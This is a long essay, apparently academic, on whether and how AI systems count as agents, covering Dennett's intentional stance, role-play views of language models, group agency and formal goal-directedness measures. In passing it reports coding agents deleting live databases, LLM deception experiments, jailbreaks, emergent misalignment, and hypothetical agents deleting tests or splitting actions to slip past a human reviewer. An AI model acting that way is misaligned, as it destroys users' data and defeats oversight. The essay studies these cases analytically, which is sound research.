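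The six definitions that Timaite and Castelle chose as typical can illustrate a tendency, but they can't show how common it is. Their conclusion also depends largely on the standard they apply. They call the older definitions incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency, but most of the engineers had not claimed that it is. Someone who defines an agent in order to build one has little need to say who would praise it for what it does.

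Their criticism of experiments on deception by language models is sharper. In their view, an experimenter who writes in the prompt that the model wants to achieve some end has already treated it as something that takes on obligations and foresees how others will react, so it is no surprise when the experiment turns up deception. The criticism is fair where an experimenter supplies a goal and then reports it as the model's own. But if the same prompt leads one model to lie often and another hardly ever, the experimenter's attitude can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times.

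The status claim explains why PocketOS's engineers asked the coding agent, and not the access key, to account for itself, which the other two claims leave unexplained. But it gives no way to predict the deletion, because a command to delete a database has the same effect whether users think of the agent as a colleague or a script. Status affects behaviour indirectly, because people give more permissions to a system they trust to act alone. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked a limited licence for self-driving cars. Revoking the licence takes cars off the road, but it doesn't show how the software steers.

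Timaite and Castelle made one forecast. They asked whether users would blame an AI agent, expect it to answer for its actions, or exchange gifts with it. To the extent that these questions sounded absurd, they said, 2025 would almost certainly not be "the year of the AI agent". That slogan is too vague for the forecast to be clearly wrong. Still, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database that July, and in December Amazon's engineers were reportedly letting Kiro change cloud systems. Firms gave these agents access without first settling whether an agent could have social obligations.

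### Explaining after the event

A common complaint about ANT is that its users can explain any event afterwards but can't predict it. In the gun example, the man may keep his goal, take over the gun's or acquire a new one, and Latour gave no rule for predicting which. He thought new goals were more common but didn't count cases. A 2025 article on AI in science, *Reassembling Agency*, raises a similar difficulty. It argues that AI-driven laboratories organise agency differently but continue a pattern that goes back to the birth of statistics in the 1700s and 1800s, so there has been no rupture. That may be right, but a new arrangement of agency would fit the conclusion that there has been a rupture equally well.

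Latour responded by claiming less for the theory. Latour (1999) described ANT as more a method for following how actors build their own worlds than an alternative social theory, and objected to the words "actor", "network" and "theory" in its name, as well as the hyphen. In a later dialogue between a professor and a puzzled doctoral student, Latour had the professor call ANT a negative argument with no positive claims about any state of affairs. The professor explains that ANT is most useful as a warning. When informants mix hardware, psychology and politics in one sentence, the student should follow the links they make before sorting these things into separate categories.

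This defence works because an accident cannot refute a method, but it also means that nobody can forecast an accident from ANT alone. ANT can give investigators more things to vary. An investigator who has followed the links at the dental software firm knows to test the form's default and the missing reviewer as well as the model, and can base predictions on the results. An AI system far more capable than any in use has no network to follow yet, so ANT offers forecasters very little, while Omohundro and Bostrom at least made claims that could turn out false.

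### Losing sight of the powerful

The feminist sociologist Monica Casper raised a political objection in 1994. According to Timaite and Castelle, she warned that attributing agency to nonhumans might deflect attention from human accountability and power. The question in her article's title is what makes a fetus an agent, and that case illustrates the worry. The more a surgeon treats a fetus as an actor, the easier it becomes to overlook the pregnant woman.

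Something similar can happen with AI. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) drew on ANT to urge criminologists to stop seeing AI agents only as tools and to recognise them as part of society, with an agency that has computational, social and legal dimensions. Campedelli acknowledged that institutions exercise agency too, but set them aside as collectives of humans and concentrated on individual machines. Although ANT is meant to take everything into account, the resulting study is about machines dealing with one another and gives little attention to the firms that run them.

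Latour could reply that following a network is how one finds the powerful. He redescribed the gun as something that the gun lobby puts into the hands of children, a description that has to include the lobby. Burrows (2026), in a commentary on the sociology of AI, makes ownership central. He argues that sociologists used to study bounded systems that might mimic human judgement, and that they now face a widespread infrastructure aligned with concentrated private ownership and state procurement. Suchman and Weber answered the worry differently, insisting that scholars spell out how humans and machines differ even while treating autonomy as relational. All of this depends on scholars choosing to follow the connections that far, which ANT permits but does not require.

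Describing AI as an agent can just as easily leave out powerful companies. Few of the papers on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues reviewed considered them. Timaite and Castelle suspect that these companies gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame can then fall on the models. In the Kiro case, Amazon instead denied that the agent had played any special part and blamed the user.

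## When does it help to treat a system, or a whole group, as having beliefs and goals?

Amazon had a commercial reason to describe Kiro as an ordinary tool, and other companies may gain from describing their models as agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed describing something as having beliefs and goals if this is a good way to predict what it will do, a test that doesn't depend on who benefits.

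### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett introduced the idea in 1971 with the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose a pawn is attacking the program's queen, and the opponent wants to know what the program will do.

She could take what Dennett called the physical stance, and work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. This should work in principle, but she would have to track an enormous number of electrical events to predict one move. From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and ask how the programmers built the program. If it looks six moves ahead and adds up the value of the pieces, she could predict the move by doing the same calculation, provided the program works as intended. From the intentional stance, she would ignore the code as well. She would assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board,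 and ask what a sensible player would do, which is probably to move the queen.

The intentional stance is a quick way to predict a chess program's moves, but it helps little when several moves are about equally good. If the programmers stored a fixed opening, someone who knows the design will predict the first few moves better. When something breaks down, people usually look for a physical explanation. *Intentional systems* (2023), an essay on Dennett's paper, gives the example of matches that fail to light because they are wet. Similarly, if a processor overheats and stops during a game, the heat explains why it stopped.

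Dennett did not think the opponent had to find out whether the program really has beliefs. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as writing that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems" because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict their behavior. Dennett left open whether any computer could be conscious.

Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. This doesn't make agency a status people grant, because their predictions can be wrong. Everyone in an office might treat a simple script as a colleague and expect it to question a strange request, but the script will run the request anyway.

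### What makes a pattern real

One worry is that people can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and goals. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, point out that the ball does nothing unless something pushes it, so physics is enough to predict its behavior and attributing moods to it adds nothing. If the man's brother joined him and each independently tried to predict Wilson's behavior from its supposed personality, we would have no reason to expect their predictions to agree.

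In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained the difference in terms of compression. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. One of his examples was printed rows of dots that alternate between ten black and ten white, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 binary digits. A message could instead give the rule and the position of each exception, using about ten digits per exception. Nine exceptions would take about 90 digits. With 90 exceptions, this simple way of listing them would no longer save anything.

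For the chess program, the full list would be a record of every circuit at every moment. The description "It wants to win and plays well" is far shorter, and an observer can use it to predict many of the moves. Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some small shapes, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and an observer can predict their path without calculating every square. On a large enough grid, someone could build a computer that plays chess. An observer who noticed that it was playing chess could predict the behaviour of a vast number of squares by looking for a good chess move.

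A compressed description is usually less accurate than a longer one, and Dennett accepted that two observers might weigh brevity against accuracy differently without either being mistaken. His argument also doesn't require the pattern to belong to a single program or body, so we can apply the intentional stance to whatever unit it predicts best.

Supporters of the agent picture can therefore apply it to a model whose habits carry over from one firm to the next. Supporters of the network picture can likewise apply it to the dental software firm, if "the firm puts Friday's release ahead of safety" predicts deletions better than any fact about the model does.

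### What the stance could attach to in a language model

It is harder to say what one is predicting with a language model than with a chess program, because a chess player knows which program she is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that a model's weights are what has the beliefs and desires, partly because the same model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of them seems to fit. The weights also stay the same during a conversation, while the thing a user talks to appears to learn the user's name. The hardware doesn't fit either, because one server can handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California.

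In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who talk to language models are talking to "quasi-agents" tied to threads of conversational memory. These have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where "quasi" leaves open whether the states are real beliefs and desires. In his view, a thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

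Beckmann and Butlin, by contrast, think it matters if a different model takes over partway through a text. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that it uses in later steps. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and influenced the words that led up to it. If a different model took over after the first two words, it would have those words but not the stored results, and might end the line with "habit". If the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost the same results from the transcript. An observer therefore has good reason to care which model is running, because the transcript may not contain the whole plan.

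People could also apply the stance to a character that the model plays. During training, a model learns to continue text by many authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that the model is not committed to any set of beliefs at the start, and that the context narrows down the beliefs and desires of a hypothetical author. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors developed a similar view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). People can say that a chatbot "wants" something roughly as they would say it of a character in a play.

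Shanahan and his co-authors illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, but it may not have settled on one. If the user goes back and asks for the answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. They also warned that playing a role can do real harm. If a chatbot persuades someone to send money to a fraudster's account, that person loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

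Shanahan thinks talk of beliefs becomes less risky as developers add to the system. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, while a robot with a camera could. A coding agent is somewhere in between, since it can at least check whether a file exists. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory would narrow the gap between role-playing needs, desires and selfhood and actually having them. A firm can make these additions to the deployed system without retraining the model.

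Keeling and Street go further and argue that characters plausibly have minds of their own. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Her friend can predict her next line from what the queen wants, but he can do just as well by assuming that Roberta wants to keep the game going. That assumption also helps him predict what happens when someone steps out of the game, so he doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a separate mind. They argue that a chat has no equivalent of Roberta. Several copies of a model, or even several different models, may produce one character's lines, and outside the chat format a trained model can behave much like a plain text predictor with no recognisable psychology. The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from the way the processing is scattered. He thinks the lasting companion that users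 seem to talk to is an illusion.

The claim that there is no equivalent of Roberta seems too hasty if the aim is to predict risk. Jailbreak prompts make a model drop its usual character, and an observer who knows only that character won't predict when this will happen. Facts about the model's weights might help with that prediction. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. When they asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. The narrow training had brought out a nastier character on an unrelated subject.

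The characters a model can play also vary in a somewhat structured way. Lu and colleagues, whose results Beckmann and Butlin summarise, had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, while another model needed 19. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like librarian to roles like ghost and demon. This suggests that an observer could describe a model by the characters it tends to play and how easily it switches between them, which the character in any one chat would not fully reveal.

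### When a group's view differs from its members' views

Companies also seem to have goals, and in *Group Agency* (2011) the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some of them really are agents. On their account, an agent is anything, with or without a brain, that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act to bring the world closer to that state.

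"The company believes this" doesn't always mean "most of the people in charge believe this". The doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges, shows why. Suppose three directors of the dental software firm are deciding whether to let a coding agent work on the live bookings. They agree that the agent should have access if and only if it is reliable and the backups are sound.

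| | Is the agent reliable? | Are the backups sound? | Give it access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's combined views are not. If the board votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the agent gets access even though two of the three directors oppose this. If the board votes only on access, it refuses the agent, but a majority rejects each reason it could give for refusing.

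List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives everyone equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. A board that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions, for example by letting its votes on the premises settle the conclusion.

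If the board does this, polling the directors about access would give an outsider the wrong forecast. The outsider would do better to treat the board as an agent that believes both premises and acts on them. The directors' votes and the procedure determine the result, so this doesn't require a mysterious group mind. But the number of directors who favour access isn't enough to work out the board's view on it.

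Group agents need a procedure for forming a consistent view, which also separates them from the larger networks that STS scholars describe. The hosting company's form, the vendor's default setting, the missing reviewer and the model all contributed to the deletion. But no procedure combined them into a consistent view, and no one could have predicted the deletion by treating the four as a group with beliefs and goals. A network account can therefore be right about the causes of an accident even when there is no larger agent to which the intentional stance applies.

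List compares companies with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human but affect society, so they raise some of the same questions about regulation. The comparison helps explain Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, in which several programs together pursue earnings although none of them has that goal. A company can likewise have an aim that few of its employees share. The comparison would be closer still if general intelligence first appeared in a collective of AI systems, as some researchers expect. But employees can restrain a company because they have lives outside it and can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. The parts of an AI system may have no comparable way to restrain the whole.

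### Where the goals come from

The chess player could use the intentional stance because she already knew what the program was trying to do. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the stance depends on this kind of knowledge. People have a good idea of what other people want, and usually know what a machine is for. They don't have the same knowledge about a very large neural network, and a theory of agency should help to settle whether ideas about human goals apply to it at all.

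Suppose a new coding agent always finishes its tasks. Its goal might be to finish them, to please the user, or to get rid of error messages. These goals lead to much the same behaviour in ordinary work, but to different behaviour when the agent could make the errors disappear by deleting the tests that produce them. An observer can use the stance to work out what follows from each goal, but not to decide which goal to assume. Ngo also objected that the stance doesn't account for agents that pursue a goal badly. A chess program that loses might be a weak player trying to win, or a strong one trying to lose.

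One could reply that enough behavioural data can replace familiarity. After a few hundred games, an observer could probably tell the weak player from the one losing on purpose. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried something similar with beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision.

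From a model's answers to some of the questions, Smolin and Wilder estimated a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, for example that a patient has kidney disease. They then used *z* to predict the answers to the other questions. For yes-or-no decisions, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β are fitted to each question. Because β has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could in principle encode almost any behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

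Some questions also specified how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a case of the disease is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary test, testing is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that assigns a probability of 25% should therefore not order the test when *r* is 2, because the threshold is 33.3%, but should order it when *r* is 4, because the threshold is 20%.

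For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to say "yes" when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, the method still worked well when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two settings and tested it on the third. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to a capable model works better than attributing them to Wilson.

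Smolin and Wilder also compared the model with its instances. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Still, one instance's answers usually helped to predict another's. The beliefs seem to belong partly to the weights and partly to the individual instance, so an observer who attributes them to only one of these may lose accuracy.

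This answers Ngo better for beliefs than for goals. The questions gave the models a goal, such as avoiding missed cases, and the experiment measured what the models believed given that goal. Inferring an unknown goal is harder because the observer has to infer the system's beliefs and competence at the same time. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that they studied only one-off decisions. Power-seeking would probably take many steps, in a situation that no one has been able to observe in advance.

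*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers can also look for goals inside a model, by searching for internal representations that could count as beliefs, desires or intentions. The "rabbit" representation is a modest success for this approach because it formed before the line it helped to produce, though a plan for one line of verse is much more limited than a lasting goal.

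### How much of the dispute is left

Dennett's test doesn't require choosing one true agent behind the deleted bookings. The model could be described as tending to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, and the firm as putting speed ahead of safety. Both descriptions could pass, and trials that vary the model and its access would show how much each one helps predict. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to make such comparisons more precise.

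Past success doesn't show which description would still work if the model or the firm changed, because a description can work for years and then fail as soon as someone changes a part it left out. The test also doesn't determine who should compensate the clinics.

On Dennett's view, if treating a coding agent as wanting to fix a bug predicts the commands it runs one afternoon, then it has that goal that afternoon. This is a much weaker condition than having the lasting aim that arguments about AI risk require.

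## Can agency be defined and measured formally?

Dennett gave no scale for how well a goal has to predict behaviour, and no procedure for finding the thing that has the goal. Computer scientists have since proposed both. Their methods work on simple examples, mostly mice looking for cheese, but someone always has to choose how to describe the system before applying them. The need for that choice might seem to support the network picture.

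### Changing the world and watching the policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Miehling and colleagues based their "functional agency" on this definition.

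In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. Over many rounds, the mouse can learn about a lasting change to a mechanism and adjust its rule, but it can't adjust to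 something an experimenter does in a single round.

The procedure for finding agents goes as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one, and draw an arrow if the other responds. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that has learned this goes left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule. There is also one from the ice's mechanism, because on very slippery ice the mouse should aim away from the cheese.
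2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so it wanted the position only as a means. Its response to the cheese passes this test. It must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, since otherwise the mouse was not responding for the sake of the result.
3. Label the variables. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule responds in this way, and getting the cheese is the goal it responds to. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

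Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under five demanding assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter every mechanism.

A thermostat can't adapt, so on its own it again fails the test. But if its designers had known that it would control a cooler instead of a heater, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the systems' policies don't change after training. This is a reason to look beyond the model. A coding agent is a mixed case, since its weights don't change while it works, but it can read that a command now does something else and choose another one.

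The choice of variables also matters. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a utility node is a variable that represents a goal.

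This doesn't make every model acceptable. In one common design for a learning system, a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" follows its advice. A detailed model contains two agents: the actor, whose goal is to follow the advice, and the critic, whose goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But an analyst who uses the detailed model and treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

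### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on this definition, propose an alternative in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They object that the earlier method doesn't determine what counts as a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same mouse example without labelling any variable as a mechanism, and the procedure then finds no agent. They also object that the method requires goals to be among the variables already, gives a yes-or-no answer where they would expect degrees, and is hard to use in practice.

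Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. E is the average over what the system does. The policies π′ are the observer's predictions. For each level of success at the goal, the observer uses the most random policy that achieves that level, so the observer assumes only the goal and how good the system is at reaching it.

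In a simpler version of the mouse example, the mouse sees the cheese on the left or the right, equally often, and moves towards it or away from it. The best prediction is then that the mouse succeeds exactly as often as it really does. If it gets the cheese in a share *a* of trials, the formula becomes

MEG = *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*) + ln 2.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Average log-probability, assuming the goal | Average log-probability, guessing | MEG (nats) |
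|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats is one bit. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores little more than a quarter of the maximum, which is 0.69 nats. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is as predictable from the cheese's location as that of a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

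They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to a region four squares long, the best policy scored 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. They then used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. These scores stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the region was. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so an observer could easily conclude that those squares were the whole goal.

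One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state, it must score at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. A system working towards something next week will therefore show signs of it tomorrow. This helps in detecting long-term aims, but it also means that the score can't always distinguish a means from an end.

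The score also depends on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the "goal" can be a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may fail to predict it in another. They suggest that changing the system's circumstances, as in the earlier method, might help separate its true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour.

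Researchers have tried a related approach on language models, first estimating what a model can do and then checking whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), most models did not make full use of their abilities, even on modest tasks that involved arranging blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only some difference. These results mildly support the agent picture, but the models are now old, and the tests measured how hard a model works towards a goal it was given, not whether it has a goal of its own.

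Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, MEG is zero however the mouse moves, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one that is wandering. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Neither example seems to show that goals depend on the observer. A maze without cheese is a poor test of whether a mouse is seeking cheese, and a calculation can have an objective answer even if it takes a lot of computation.

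Their point about granularity is more troubling, and it strengthens Ngo's objection that different goals can fit the same behaviour. An experimenter can replace a piece of cheese to find out whether the mouse wanted that piece or any cheese, but some other distinction will always remain untested.

### Four choices before a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make it their main claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency depends on prior choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

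The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning program's random-number generator can be counted as inside or outside the agent, and this choice can change which policy is best.

It is also unclear what counts as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball, so it would be odd to say that the wall acted. It makes more sense to say that a bird acts when it flaps its wings. But Abel and colleagues rely on the earlier causal method to tell such cases apart, and its results depend on the variables used.

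Goals are hard to use in a formal definition of agency because almost any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, fits some goal. To exclude trivial goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful.

A program that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The same question of definition arises for a language model with frozen weights.

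Abel and colleagues describe their argument as "purely philosophical", and they don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof. They show fairly convincingly that an observer has to make these choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. For example, whether a train is moving depends on whether one measures against the platform or the Sun, but someone trying to board it has a good reason to choose the platform.

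### Moving the boundary

Suppose the dental software firm replaces its missing reviewer and gives the coding agent 200 clean-up jobs, half on test copies and half on live databases. The agent proposes deleting the database every time. The reviewer approves all 100 proposals for test copies and stops 60 of the 100 for live databases.

We can draw the boundary around the agent and look at its proposals, or around the agent and the reviewer and look at what happens to the databases. We can also consider two possible goals. The MEG formula then gives four scores:

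| Boundary | Goal: delete the database | Goal: delete only test copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.69 | 0 |
| Agent plus reviewer | 0.08 | 0.19 |

On its own, the agent appears to have the goal of deleting things, while the agent and reviewer together look like a system that tries to protect live data, with moderate success. Neither description is wrong. But the agent's 0.69 is not very impressive, because a one-line script that always deletes would get the same score. To distinguish the agent from the script, the firm could give both the information that deletion no longer removes duplicate appointments. An agent with the goal of removing duplicates would try another method, but the script would keep deleting.

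The result of the yes-or-no test can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. If the hosting company stopped keeping backups, the reviewer might become stricter while the agent kept making the same proposals. The agent and reviewer together would adapt to the change, but the agent alone would not.

It would be more worrying if the agent's proposals changed with the reviewer's habits. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and find that a system pursuing its goal optimally will generally take the chance of an override into account. If the coding agent started splitting deletions into small steps because this reviewer approves small steps, that would be evidence that the agent has a different goal from the reviewer's.

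If the agent and the reviewer had exactly the same goal, the procedure would count them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to fix it. By contrast, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour, so counting the two as one could be correct. According to the paper, earlier formal work defined only individual agents.

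### Why this doesn't establish the network picture

The fact that agency depends on where we draw the boundary is no more reason to attribute it to a network, such as the firm, than to the model alone. As with the citizen-gun, someone still has to say which network.

Frames also differ in how well they predict, and Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between them by their predictive or explanatory power. In the clean-up jobs, for example, the firm should treat the agent and the reviewer as one system to predict how many live databases it will lose next month with the same staff. It would then expect to lose about 40 in every 100, whereas the agent's proposals alone would lead it to expect to lose all 100.

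A frame is useful to the extent that what it describes stays the same when other things change. If the reviewer resigns, for example, a forecast based on the pair's past results will be badly wrong. The agent's proposals probably won't change, so the description of the agent alone gives the better forecast. But if the firm keeps the reviewer and switches to a model that asks before deleting anything, a forecast based only on the old agent's habits will be wrong.

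Choosing frames by predictive power still requires choosing what to predict. That choice is not entirely arbitrary, because the clinics care about their bookings however anyone defines an agent.

### Should agency depend on an observer?

Some researchers think frame-dependence gives up too much. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

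- Class I systems respond directly to their input and have no memory, like a simple thermostat.
- Class II systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule. An example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it before.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their past activity.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III isn't enough. They also simulated an example of each class. As the input frequency rose, the thermostat responded with constant strength and the memristor settled to a constant response. A memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity kept changing how strongly it responded.

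This tests something real, but the result still depends on the observer's choices. Fixed equations determine how the adjustable memristor's sensitivity changes, so if an observer counts the sensitivity as part of its memory and the equations as its rule, it belongs in Class II. MacDermott and colleagues found the same difficulty with mechanism variables. Similarly, a language model in use might be in Class II, with its weights as the rule and the conversation as its memory, while the model together with the developer who retrains it would be in Class III.

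Kagan and colleagues are right that the question "Is it an agent?" has no objective answer if agency is frame-dependent. But a question that specifies the boundary, the goal and the trials can have one. People who disagree about agency should still calculate the same MEG score from those specifications, just as people on a train and on the platform can agree on the train's speed relative to the ground.

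*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different worry. If a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent needs another to define its own, and so on without end. This regress isn't a serious problem, because observers draw the boundary only to describe and predict what the system does, and the system can act without it. The coding agent, for example, can delete a database before anyone has decided where the agent ends.

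## Do language models keep the same values and aims across contexts, runs and copies?

An observer can choose where to draw an agent's boundary, but whether what is inside stays the same is an empirical question. Arguments about power-seeking depend on a model's aims lasting over time, in new situations and across copies. Most experiments have instead tested whether a model's answers about its preferences are consistent with one another, which is easier to measure.

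### Turning choices into a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model picked each one.

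They then tried to summarise all these choices with a single score for each outcome, its utility. They assumed that the score varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher score at that moment. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

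where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices.

Suppose the means are 1 for curing a disease, 0 for getting a parrot and −1 for owing $100, and each variance is 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the cure over the parrot 84% of the time, the parrot over the debt also 84% of the time, and the cure over the debt 98% of the time. If the model instead chose the debt over the cure half the time, and the other two percentages stayed the same, no set of means and variances could reproduce all three. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices follow one ranking.

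The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples contained a cycle, like the one that cost the purchasing agent $150 for a round trip between three cities. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical tools could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, so the ranking is probably more than a pattern the researchers imposed on the answers.

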